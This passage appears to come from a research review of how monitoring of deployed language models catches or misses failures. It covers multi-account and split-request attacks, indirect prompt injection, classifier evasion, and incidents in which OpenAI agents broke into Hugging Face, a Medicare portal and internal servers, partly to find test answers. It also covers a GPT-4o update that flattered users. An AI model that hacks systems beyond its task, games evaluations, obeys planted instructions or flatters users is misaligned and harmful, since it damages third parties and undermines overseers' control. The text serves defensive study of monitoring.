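Magnet's other weakness is that an attacker can open several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that compares conversations across accounts (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, 2026). It gives each request a suspicion score and clusters similar requests from all users. If the highest scores in a cluster add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the related conversations together. Five requests that each score 0.4 might pass individually, but their total of 2.0 could trigger this review.

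Brown and colleagues hid attacks on computer security exercises in simulated traffic. Isak and Dressman do not give false positive rates, so the table's rates for their detectors are estimated from precision and recall, assuming that half of their scenarios were attacks.

| Monitor | Harmless conversations per harmful one | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each conversation separately (Isak and Dressman) | not applicable | 44.6% | about 2% |
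| 20 most suspicious messages per user | not applicable | 72.0% | about 4% |
| Magnet | not applicable | 75.0% | about 4% |
| Each conversation separately (Brown and colleagues) | 10 | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| Clusters across accounts | 10 | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| Each conversation separately (Brown and colleagues) | 100 | 55% | 1.47% |
| Clusters across accounts | 100 | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The two studies used different attacks, so their recalls are not comparable. Brown and colleagues also counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, even if others had succeeded. Clustering helps moderately, and recall is lower when harmless traffic is heavier. A large service may have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. With a million harmless conversations a day, a monitor with a false positive rate of 1.47% would wrongly interrupt 14,700 of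 them.

Six testers with full access to the monitor then attacked it for two months. The monitor became more likely to flag a request when related activity had accumulated in other conversations. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then leveled off, which is another reason to doubt that longer transcripts alone will reveal gradual harm.

Even a monitor that catches a split request may do so too late. Pramod and colleagues define a window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal. Recall then has three parts:

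recall = share flagged early + share flagged in the window + share flagged late

A monitor with 90% recall might flag 40% of the attacks early, 30% in the window and 20% late. It would then warn in time about at most 70%, and many of its early flags might be guesses, because the agent had not yet done anything harmful. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 simulated records of agents at work. The monitors that judged the agent's actions distinguished split attacks from harmless tasks well, with an AUROC of 0.95, but all the monitors were poor at placing their first flag inside the window, which had a median length of 10 messages for these attacks. An early flag may still be useful if it only prompts a human review, so requiring the first flag to fall inside the window is stricter than some operators need.

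### Instructions in documents and harmful steps by agents

In indirect prompt injection, the user's prompt is harmless and the attack comes from something the application reads. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a hotel booking in their e-mail:

| Step | Tool call | Text the tool returns | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the inbox for the hotel's name | Three messages | Normal |
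| 2 | Open the latest message | Booking details and a planted instruction | The attack enters |
| 3 | Send a passport scan to an unknown address | Confirmation | The agent obeys the attacker |
| 4 | Open the hotel's map | A map | The agent returns to the user's task |

A log with only the prompt and final answer would show a booking request and a correct reply. To find the failure, the operator needs the text returned in step 2 and the address used in step 3.

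In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a small detector on logs of this kind. It turns each step into an embedding of the tool's name, the agent's stated reasoning, the tool's inputs and the returned text. It adds four simple features, such as whether the agent sent something to an address outside the user's known contacts. It then uses all the steps together to predict whether the agent obeyed an injected instruction and to label each step.

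In the test, DriftNet caught 763 of 775 successful attacks (98.5%) and flagged 8 of 525 ordinary runs (1.5%). It also flagged 6 of 204 runs with harmless content that resembled an attack, and none of the 218 in which the agent had ignored a planted instruction. A simple model that used features such as the number of steps and a list of suspicious words caught 57.9% of attacks and flagged 9.0% of ordinary runs. The simple model did worst when the agent obeyed a planted instruction for one or two steps and then returned to the user's task. It caught 11.1% of these cases, compared with 98.6% for DriftNet. When the agent obeyed an instruction several steps after reading it, the simple model caught 17.1% and DriftNet 93.2%.

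These results are probably too optimistic for real traffic. One language model generated all the runs, and a lookup based only on the fictional users and contacts in them could classify 86% of the runs correctly. DriftNet's text embeddings include these identities, although its four added features do not. The test also contained almost as many attacks as harmless runs. If only one run in 10,000 involved a successful attack, fewer than 1% of DriftNet's flags would be correct at the same error rates.

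A monitor should score the agent's actions as well as the text it reads. For injected instructions, Pramod and colleagues' monitors reached an AUROC of 0.99 when they scored actions but only 0.52, close to chance, when they scored content. The gap was especially large because the harmless runs contained the same planted instructions as the harmful ones and differed only in that the agent didn't obey them. Operators still have to make this distinction, because an agent that obeyed may have sent out someone's passport, while an ignored instruction may need only a note about the web page it came from.

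An agent can also take a harmful step when nobody has attacked it. If a user asks it to free some disk space, it may delete the only backup. The prompt and all the retrieved text are ordinary, and the first sign of trouble is the delete command. DriftNet was trained to recognise injected instructions, so it may miss this. Pramod and colleagues argue that monitors should judge actions regardless of where the danger comes from. That seems right, although they tested only split requests and injected instructions.

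Complete logs help an operator find and repair such damage, but they cannot restore a deleted backup. Natanzi and Tang recommend transaction logs for tools, narrow permissions, and human approval. Approval matters most for steps the operator cannot reverse. In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, the median window for an injected instruction was two messages, too short for a person to intervene unless the system waits.

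### Safety scores that are wrong

Inputs tuned against one safety classifier can get low harm scores from it while remaining harmful. A monitor that tracks only those scores can miss such inputs, even if the prompts are strange. Leong tested this with 22 inputs tuned against DeBERTa, one of the four classifiers in the main study. The drift monitor on DeBERTa's scores raised no alarm in 38 of 40 runs. Llama Guard 3 gave most of the same inputs high scores, and a monitor on its scores raised an alarm in 14 of the 40 runs.

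The result shows that this failure can happen, but it does not reliably measure how often. All 40 runs used the same 22 inputs, and Leong thinks this kind of monitor can barely detect a set that small. The program also cut off the tuned part of four inputs, so DeBERTa scored those four correctly.

Comparing two classifiers' scores on each input works better than watching one classifier for drift. DeBERTa scored all 49 of the altered prompts described earlier as safe, but on 37 of them Llama Guard's score was different enough to raise an alarm. When Leong replaced the tuned text with random text of the same length, only 6 of the 49 raised an alarm, so gibberish alone does not explain the disagreement.

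A second classifier has weaknesses of its own. GPT-4o-mini, for example, flagged only 31 of the 49 prompts in Spanish, 10 fewer than in English. An attacker who knows about both classifiers may also be able to evade them together. In a small test with two closely related classifiers, inputs tuned against both got past them in 6 of the 13 cases where both had originally recognised the request as harmful. Operators therefore have a reason to keep the second classifier's identity private.

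### Safety scores that are missing

Some operators use a reasoning model as the safety classifier. It writes hidden reasoning before its answer, and that reasoning counts towards the limit on output tokens. Leong asked three reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to score 100 prompts each with a limit of 16 tokens. None returned a valid score, because the reasoning used up all the tokens. With a limit of 500 tokens, they returned 299 valid scores out of 300 and separated harmful prompts from harmless ones perfectly.

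In an initial screen, 12 of 31 models returned empty replies, which Leong's program scored as 1.0, or "unsafe", so these models appeared to classify every prompt as unsafe. A program with the opposite default would have passed every harmful prompt. Leong did not observe such a program in use, but it would be easy to write one by accident.

A limit that is slightly too low could be worse than a limit of 16 tokens, because the operator might not notice the problem. The o3 model needed 46 tokens to return a valid score for half of the simple harmless prompts, but 117 for half of the harmful prompts with tuned text attached. At 80 tokens, Leong's fitted curve gives a valid score for more than 99% of the harmless prompts, while the measured share for the harmful ones was 13%. An operator who tested the system only on harmless prompts would conclude that it worked. The harmful prompts were also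 longer and stranger than the harmless ones, so their harmfulness may not explain why they needed more tokens.

This failure is easier to fix than others in this section. The program should record a missing score as missing, retry with a higher limit, and hold the request or send it to another classifier if the retry fails. The daily share of missing scores should have its own alarm.

### Records that do not exist or that nobody may read

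A hospital may send patients' questions to a model under a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the provider does not store prompts or answers after handling them. The provider can still score a request while it is in memory and block the answer. But it cannot later search for copies of a new jailbreak, rescore old prompts with a better classifier or give a sample to human labellers. If the hospital keeps its own log, it can do this itself. Otherwise the provider may be able to keep counts and scores without the text, if the agreement allows it.

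Short retention periods cause a milder version of the same problem. If an operator deletes conversations after 30 days, and someone requests two parts of a harmful project 40 days apart, no reviewer can read both requests together. Magnet could still connect them because it keeps a list of ones and zeros for each user and does not need the old text. The second stage of Brown and colleagues' monitor reads the earlier conversations, so that monitor would miss the connection. Magnet's list of a person's suspected capabilities is itself sensitive, though, and a privacy rule that covers the conversations may cover the list too.

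The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, usually has no logs of its use, so they have to rely on tests before release and on reports from people who encounter misuse. Even an operator with excellent logs may see only part of an attack. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, planned the work and passed small tasks to GPT-5.2. The open-weight model solved none of a set of difficult security exercises alone in a standard set-up, but it solved 37% to 40% with this help. The monitor read only GPT-5.2's conversations, which contained the tasks but not the plan.

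Better monitoring across accounts also requires more personal data. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment methods, device fingerprints or IP addresses, which are harder for an attacker to change than a user name. But IP addresses would also link thousands of students on one university network. Natanzi and Tang include employees who abuse their access to logs among the attackers an operator has to consider, and such employees can do more damage with a more detailed log.

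Anthropic's tool Clio uses a language model to summarise conversations, then groups similar summaries so that analysts can read descriptions of the groups without opening individual conversations. This can reveal a new kind of misuse that many people share. It is much less suited to finding a single attacker, because Clio leaves out very small groups to protect privacy. Brown and colleagues also consider this approach, which repeatedly groups all past conversations, too slow and expensive for live monitoring.

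### Slow drift in the reference window

An operator with complete records and correct scores can still miss a change that is slow enough. Suppose that requests for fake product reviews rise by 0.5 percentage points of all traffic every week. A monitor compares each week with the average of the previous four and raises an alarm if the difference reaches 2 points. Those four weeks are on average 2.5 weeks earlier, so the difference is always 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 points. The monitor never raises an alarm, although after a year these requests' share of traffic has risen by 26 percentage points.

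In general, if the share rises by r points a week and the reference covers the previous L weeks, then

difference = r × (L + 1) / 2

The monitor misses any steady rise of less than 0.8 points a week when it uses a four-week reference and a threshold of 2 points. With a fixed reference from before the rise, the difference would pass the threshold in the fifth week, but the monitor would also keep raising alarms after any harmless change that lasted.

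One solution is to leave a gap between the four reference weeks and the week under test. With a 12-week gap, the difference becomes 0.5 × (12 + 2.5) = 7.25 points, which the monitor detects easily. The reference still moves forward, so a harmless change stops causing alarms after about four months. The operator should also have people label a sample of each week's traffic before that week enters the reference, because otherwise the fake reviews will eventually count as normal even with the gap.

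## Whether logged signals came before known failures

An operator can compare past alarms with past failures to see how often a warning came first. This comparison is easy to get wrong because almost any alarm looks like a warning to someone who already knows that a failure followed.

### How to judge a warning

Before looking at the failures, the operator has to choose the signal and the threshold, define what counts as a failure, and set a warning window. The window is the longest time after an alarm in which a failure still counts as predicted. Without it, someone could credit an alarm in March with predicting a failure in November.

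Suppose a chat service raises an alarm whenever the daily share of refusals passes a fixed threshold, and uses a seven-day window. In one year it has 20 alarms and six failures, and no windows overlap.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Failures with an alarm in the week before | 4 of 6 |
| Alarms that no failure followed | 16 of 20 |
| Lead times | 6 days, 5 days, 2 days, 3 hours |
| Failures with enough lead time, if a response takes 3 days | 2 of 6 |

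Four out of six sounds good, but the windows cover 140 days, or 38% of the year. If the six failures had fallen on random dates, an average of 2.3 would have landed inside a window, and four or more would have done so in about 16% of years. In general, if the windows cover a share q of the time and there are n failures, the probability that at least h of them fall inside by chance is

P = Σᵢ₌ₕⁿ C(n, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

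where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i failures out of n. A longer window improves the record and makes it worth less. With a window of 30 days, 20 evenly spaced alarms would cover the whole year and "predict" every failure in it.

Serious failures are also rare, which limits what any such record can prove. If alarms preceded all five failures in a record, the lower 95% confidence limit on recall would be only 55%. With thirty out of thirty, it would be 90%. Few operators will have thirty serious failures, so they may have to use near misses, but a signal that precedes near misses may not precede serious failures.

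If an alarm leads the operator to stop an attack in time, no failure follows, and a simple count treats the alarm as false. The operator should therefore record what reviewers found after each alarm and what they did about it. The operator can also run a finished monitor on logs from before it existed, when nobody could have acted on its alarms. This works only if the monitor's developers didn't use the failures in those logs to build it.

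### Signals picked out after the failure

Most public evidence about early warnings comes from investigations that start from a known failure and work backwards. Suppose an investigator examines 200 daily metrics, such as refusals in each language and blocked calls to each tool, over the 30 days before the failure. That makes 6,000 values. If each has a 1% chance of looking unusual in ordinary times, about 60 will look unusual even if none is connected to the failure.

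The investigator also knows what the failure was, and so will notice the unusual values that fit it. After an agent leaks files, for example, a rise in blocked uploads three weeks earlier will seem more important than a rise in Portuguese prompts on the same day. If blocked uploads rose by 12%, that does not show that an alarm set at 10% would have been a useful warning. Nobody had proposed that signal or threshold beforehand, and nobody has counted how often blocked uploads rise by 12% without a leak.

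One remedy for hindsight bias is to hide the outcome from the people who read the logs. The operator could mix the logs from 10 weeks before failures with those from 90 quiet weeks and ask analysts which weeks look dangerous. If they pick 7 of the 10 weeks before failures (70%) and 27 of the 90 quiet weeks (30%), the logs contain some warning. An ordinary incident review would miss the 27 false alarms because it examines only the weeks before failures.

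Precision in this exercise is 21% (7 of 34), but it would be only about 4.5% if a failure followed one week in 50.

### Five incidents

OpenAI's release of a flattering version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, is one of the few failures of a deployed model with a public timeline. In four more incidents, all within about a month in 2026, OpenAI's agents got into computer systems without permission during internal training and evaluation. These four incidents are not independent of one another, and the agents lacked many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. The agents' prompts were tasks OpenAI had set, so these incidents cannot show how a wave of hostile users looks in a log.

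| Incident | Were the prompts unusual? | Signal before the failure | Who noticed first | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, released 24–25 April 2025 | No | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off | Testers had doubts before release; OpenAI recognised the problem from early use and user feedback | About three days from the start of the release |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal, 18 June 2026 | No, a question about spending on medicines | Another agency's site had refused the agent's requests | OpenAI, in a later review | Up to 55 days |
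| OpenAI's shared software server, from 26 June 2026 | Not for a test of hacking skill | Staff had seen agents misuse the server in late May | OpenAI's security monitoring | One day to an alert, nine to recognise the compromise |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | Not for a test of hacking skill | Staff observations in May, alerts on 27 June and 5 July | Hugging Face | Two to five days for Hugging Face, nine for OpenAI |
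| OpenAI's research cluster, 19 July 2026 | Not for a test of hacking skill | All of the signals above | OpenAI's security monitoring | The same day |

The signals in the table came from people, networks and tool calls. No one reported that an unusual prompt had served as a warning in any of these cases. A detector trained on ordinary chat would probably have flagged the hacking tasks, but it would have done so in every run, including those where the agents stayed within bounds.

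### A warning from testers

OpenAI began to release the GPT-4o update on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday started to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

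This failure began with a change to the model, so a monitor that read only prompts would have had nothing to detect at the start. OpenAI's tests on fixed datasets generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

User approval was a particularly poor signal here because OpenAI had used it in training. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. A model that has learned to win approval is likely to get good ratings, so an operator watching for a rise in thumbs-down ratings could have seen fewer of them while the harm grew.

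The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", though they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The warning came early enough to act on, since postponing a release takes no preparation.

The value of the testers' doubts as a warning depends on how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. If they had raised such doubts about five updates and only one had gone wrong, the precision would be 20%. That might still justify delaying each of the five by a week, given how many people use the product. OpenAI's account describes only the doubts about this update, so the precision is unknown.

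OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests before each release and allowing concerns about behaviour to block a launch even when other measurements look good. Because the company sets the tests in advance, it can check how well they predicted later failures. It could do the same with testers' impressions if the testers wrote down a verdict before seeing any other results.

### Signals before the Hugging Face breach

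On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. It didn't yet know whose system it was. Four days later OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own. They had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and were looking for the answers.

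OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes three occasions on which staff had seen something wrong:

| Signal | Response | Days before 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May, a team saw an agent use a shared server as a message board, and agents reach the internet without permission | Those in charge of incident response were still unaware of the board's significance in early July | About 46 |
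| On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning of the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | 14 |
| On 5 July, monitoring raised an alert after the server had failed | Staff took the server offline, closed several routes and resumed the tests on 7 July | 6 |

Each signal left days or weeks to act, far longer than it takes to stop a test. On 27 June the responders found the right evaluation and the message board, so the monitoring worked that time and the mistake was the decision that followed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on, and OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response.

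The decision of 27 June looks less careless if the on-call staff were used to seeing harmless alerts. ExploitGym tasks require agents to attack computers, so some scanning is expected. If the tool raised a similar alert every week, there would be an alert in the fortnight before every failure. OpenAI's account covers the alerts connected with the incident, but to judge the tool we would also need to know how many alerts in those months led to nothing.

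Some apparent warnings may have had no connection with the breach. On 26 May, agents doing unrelated research also used exposed user credentials to write to Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July attack, but an investigator searching old logs for "Hugging Face" might count it as preparation.

OpenAI's later analysis of a training run shows how much the choice of measure matters. The company reviewed the agents' written reasoning to see how often they had communicated without permission. The overall rate stayed roughly constant during training, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents were not supposed to have, rose sharply. An engineer who had chosen in advance to track only the overall rate would have had no warning, though the rate of serious cases might have given a good one. Knowing about the incident makes it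 easy to assume that everyone would have chosen to track the serious cases.

These earlier signals have had little outside checking. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study only the events of the incident from 7 to 13 July. The account of May and June therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own investigation.

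### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face used anomaly detection on security records, not prompts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system in which a language model separates security signals from daily noise. Several signals together revealed the attack. The attackers had moved through the company's systems over a weekend. The disclosure, published on a Thursday, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which means between two and five days after 11 July. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that some of the delay was in reaching people.

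OpenAI took longer. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity by internal accounts, and the investigation found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already done so. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, citing people familiar with the investigation, also reports that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat.

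The 19 July alert came on the same day as the attack on OpenAI's research cluster. This was the fastest detection among the five incidents, but it wasn't an early warning. Axios reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

The breach also led to some very suspicious prompts, but they came afterwards, from Hugging Face, the victim. Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then used an open-weight model on its own computers. A provider that treated a burst of blocked prompts as a sign of a coming attack would have been several days late and would have suspected the victim.

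### Monitors that would have caught it

After an incident, companies often say that a new monitor would have caught it. OpenAI now monitors its agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, and says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

A day's warning would be enough under OpenAI's new rules. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The requirement to pause may matter more than the monitor, since the alert of 27 June came two weeks early but did not stop the test.

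The claim is plausible, but OpenAI revised and expanded the monitor after the incident, when it knew what to look for. The company gives no false alarm rate for the monitor. A fairer test would be to run the unchanged monitor on records from other months and count every alert. OpenAI seems able to do this, because it has already reviewed millions of past runs.

The safety classifiers that OpenAI uses in its products would also have flagged the agents' answers in ExploitGym, but they would have flagged harmless runs as well, because the test asks for attacks. They could have prevented the breach by blocking the test altogether, but they could not have identified which run was about to go wrong.

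OpenAI also tried a safeguard in which a second model reviews any tool call that needs special permission. The second model flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. Because it judges individual actions, it can in principle distinguish an agent that is solving its task from one that is leaving the test environment. But the reported runs all came from the incident, so they give a rough idea of recall but not of the false positive rate.

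Results from the research environment may not carry over to deployed products. OpenAI built a new evaluation of how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, that rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the system prompt and software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. An operator that wants to predict failures in its service should therefore test the model in the set-up its users get.

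### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model was given a question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, such tasks are meant to teach models to find and analyse published information. The model got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

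Australian documents released in November 2026 make it possible to divide up the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to compile a timeline:

| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The model enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency in charge | 84 |
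| 11 September | The agency's staff see the e-mail | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 89 |

Detection accounts for at most 55 of the 89 days, and the other 34 passed after OpenAI knew. The e-mail went to an address for tips from the public, where it waited about 36 hours for a daily check. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the prime minister said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to notify the government. OpenAI apologised for how it handled its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

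The records contained a possible warning. Before the agent turned to the Medicare portal, it had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. An attempt to get around a refusal might have been a reason to stop the agent. Both events belonged to the same task, so there was probably too little time to respond with anything but an automatic block.

Refused requests alone would make a poor alarm because agents that browse the web probably often encounter paywalls, login pages and sites that block automated visitors. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. If 1% of one billion runs included a refused request, a monitor that reacted to every refusal would flag ten million runs. The operator would need a narrower signal, such as repeated attempts to get past the same refusal, and would have to count how often those attempts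 occur in harmless runs.

OpenAI found the access only because it began searching old records after the Hugging Face breach. If it had noticed the access in June, the Medicare incident would have been a warning 23 days before the breach. An organisation that looks for past failures only after a big one will tend to find the warnings too late to prevent it.

The description of the incident also changed. According to the e-mail of 10 September, OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the statement relayed by IT-Online lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. If a monitor is scored by the severity of the failures it predicted, its scores will probably need revising as investigations continue.

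### How many failures raise no alarm

Five incidents are too few to estimate how often monitoring misses a failure. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) collects a larger set. The title refers to failures during which every measurement in use looks normal. Bajaj calls the blindness incidental if a measurement that nobody had set up would have revealed the problem from the available data, and structural if no measurement based on those data could have revealed it.

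OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI could have tested for it and later did. A monitor that has access only to prompts cannot detect the same failure as long as users' prompts stay the same.

Bajaj assembled 36 public incidents and 14 composite ones, and based the main result on the 36 public ones. In 19 of these (53%), no monitoring alert occurred, and people discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. Five of the 19 were failures of the evaluation system itself, which the paper classifies as silent by definition. Without that category, the share is 14 of 31 (45%).

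Neither figure is a good estimate for deployed language models. The collection includes other kinds of software, such as Horizon, the accounting system that led to wrongful prosecutions of British sub-postmasters. Bajaj labelled the incidents alone. An independent engineer classified 20 of them and agreed on the type of failure every time, but did not check whether the incidents had been silent.

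A larger problem is that many of the incidents come from court documents, regulators and the press. A failure that an alarm reveals within ten minutes seldom ends in court, so silent failures are probably overrepresented. Bajaj replies that the collection includes infrastructure failures, which were all detected fairly quickly. But detected failures may still have become public less often than silent ones. The labels also record only whether an alert occurred, not whether it came before the failure.

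### Changes that leave accuracy intact

Alarms can also follow real changes that do no measurable damage, as with the handwritten digits in Rabanser and colleagues' tests. Bajaj cites a more recent example, Pandey's study of AI agents, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of the agents' outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Monitoring diversity, but not accuracy, would have raised an alarm.

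Bajaj treats this as a failure that the accuracy figure did not show, but whether it is one depends on the service. A tool that looks up tax rates can give everyone the same answer in the same words, so an alarm about diversity would be false. For an assistant that helps people write stories, the same change could be a serious loss of quality, even if no fact is wrong. An operator who decides which case applies only after the alarm can make the monitor look as good or as bad as they like.
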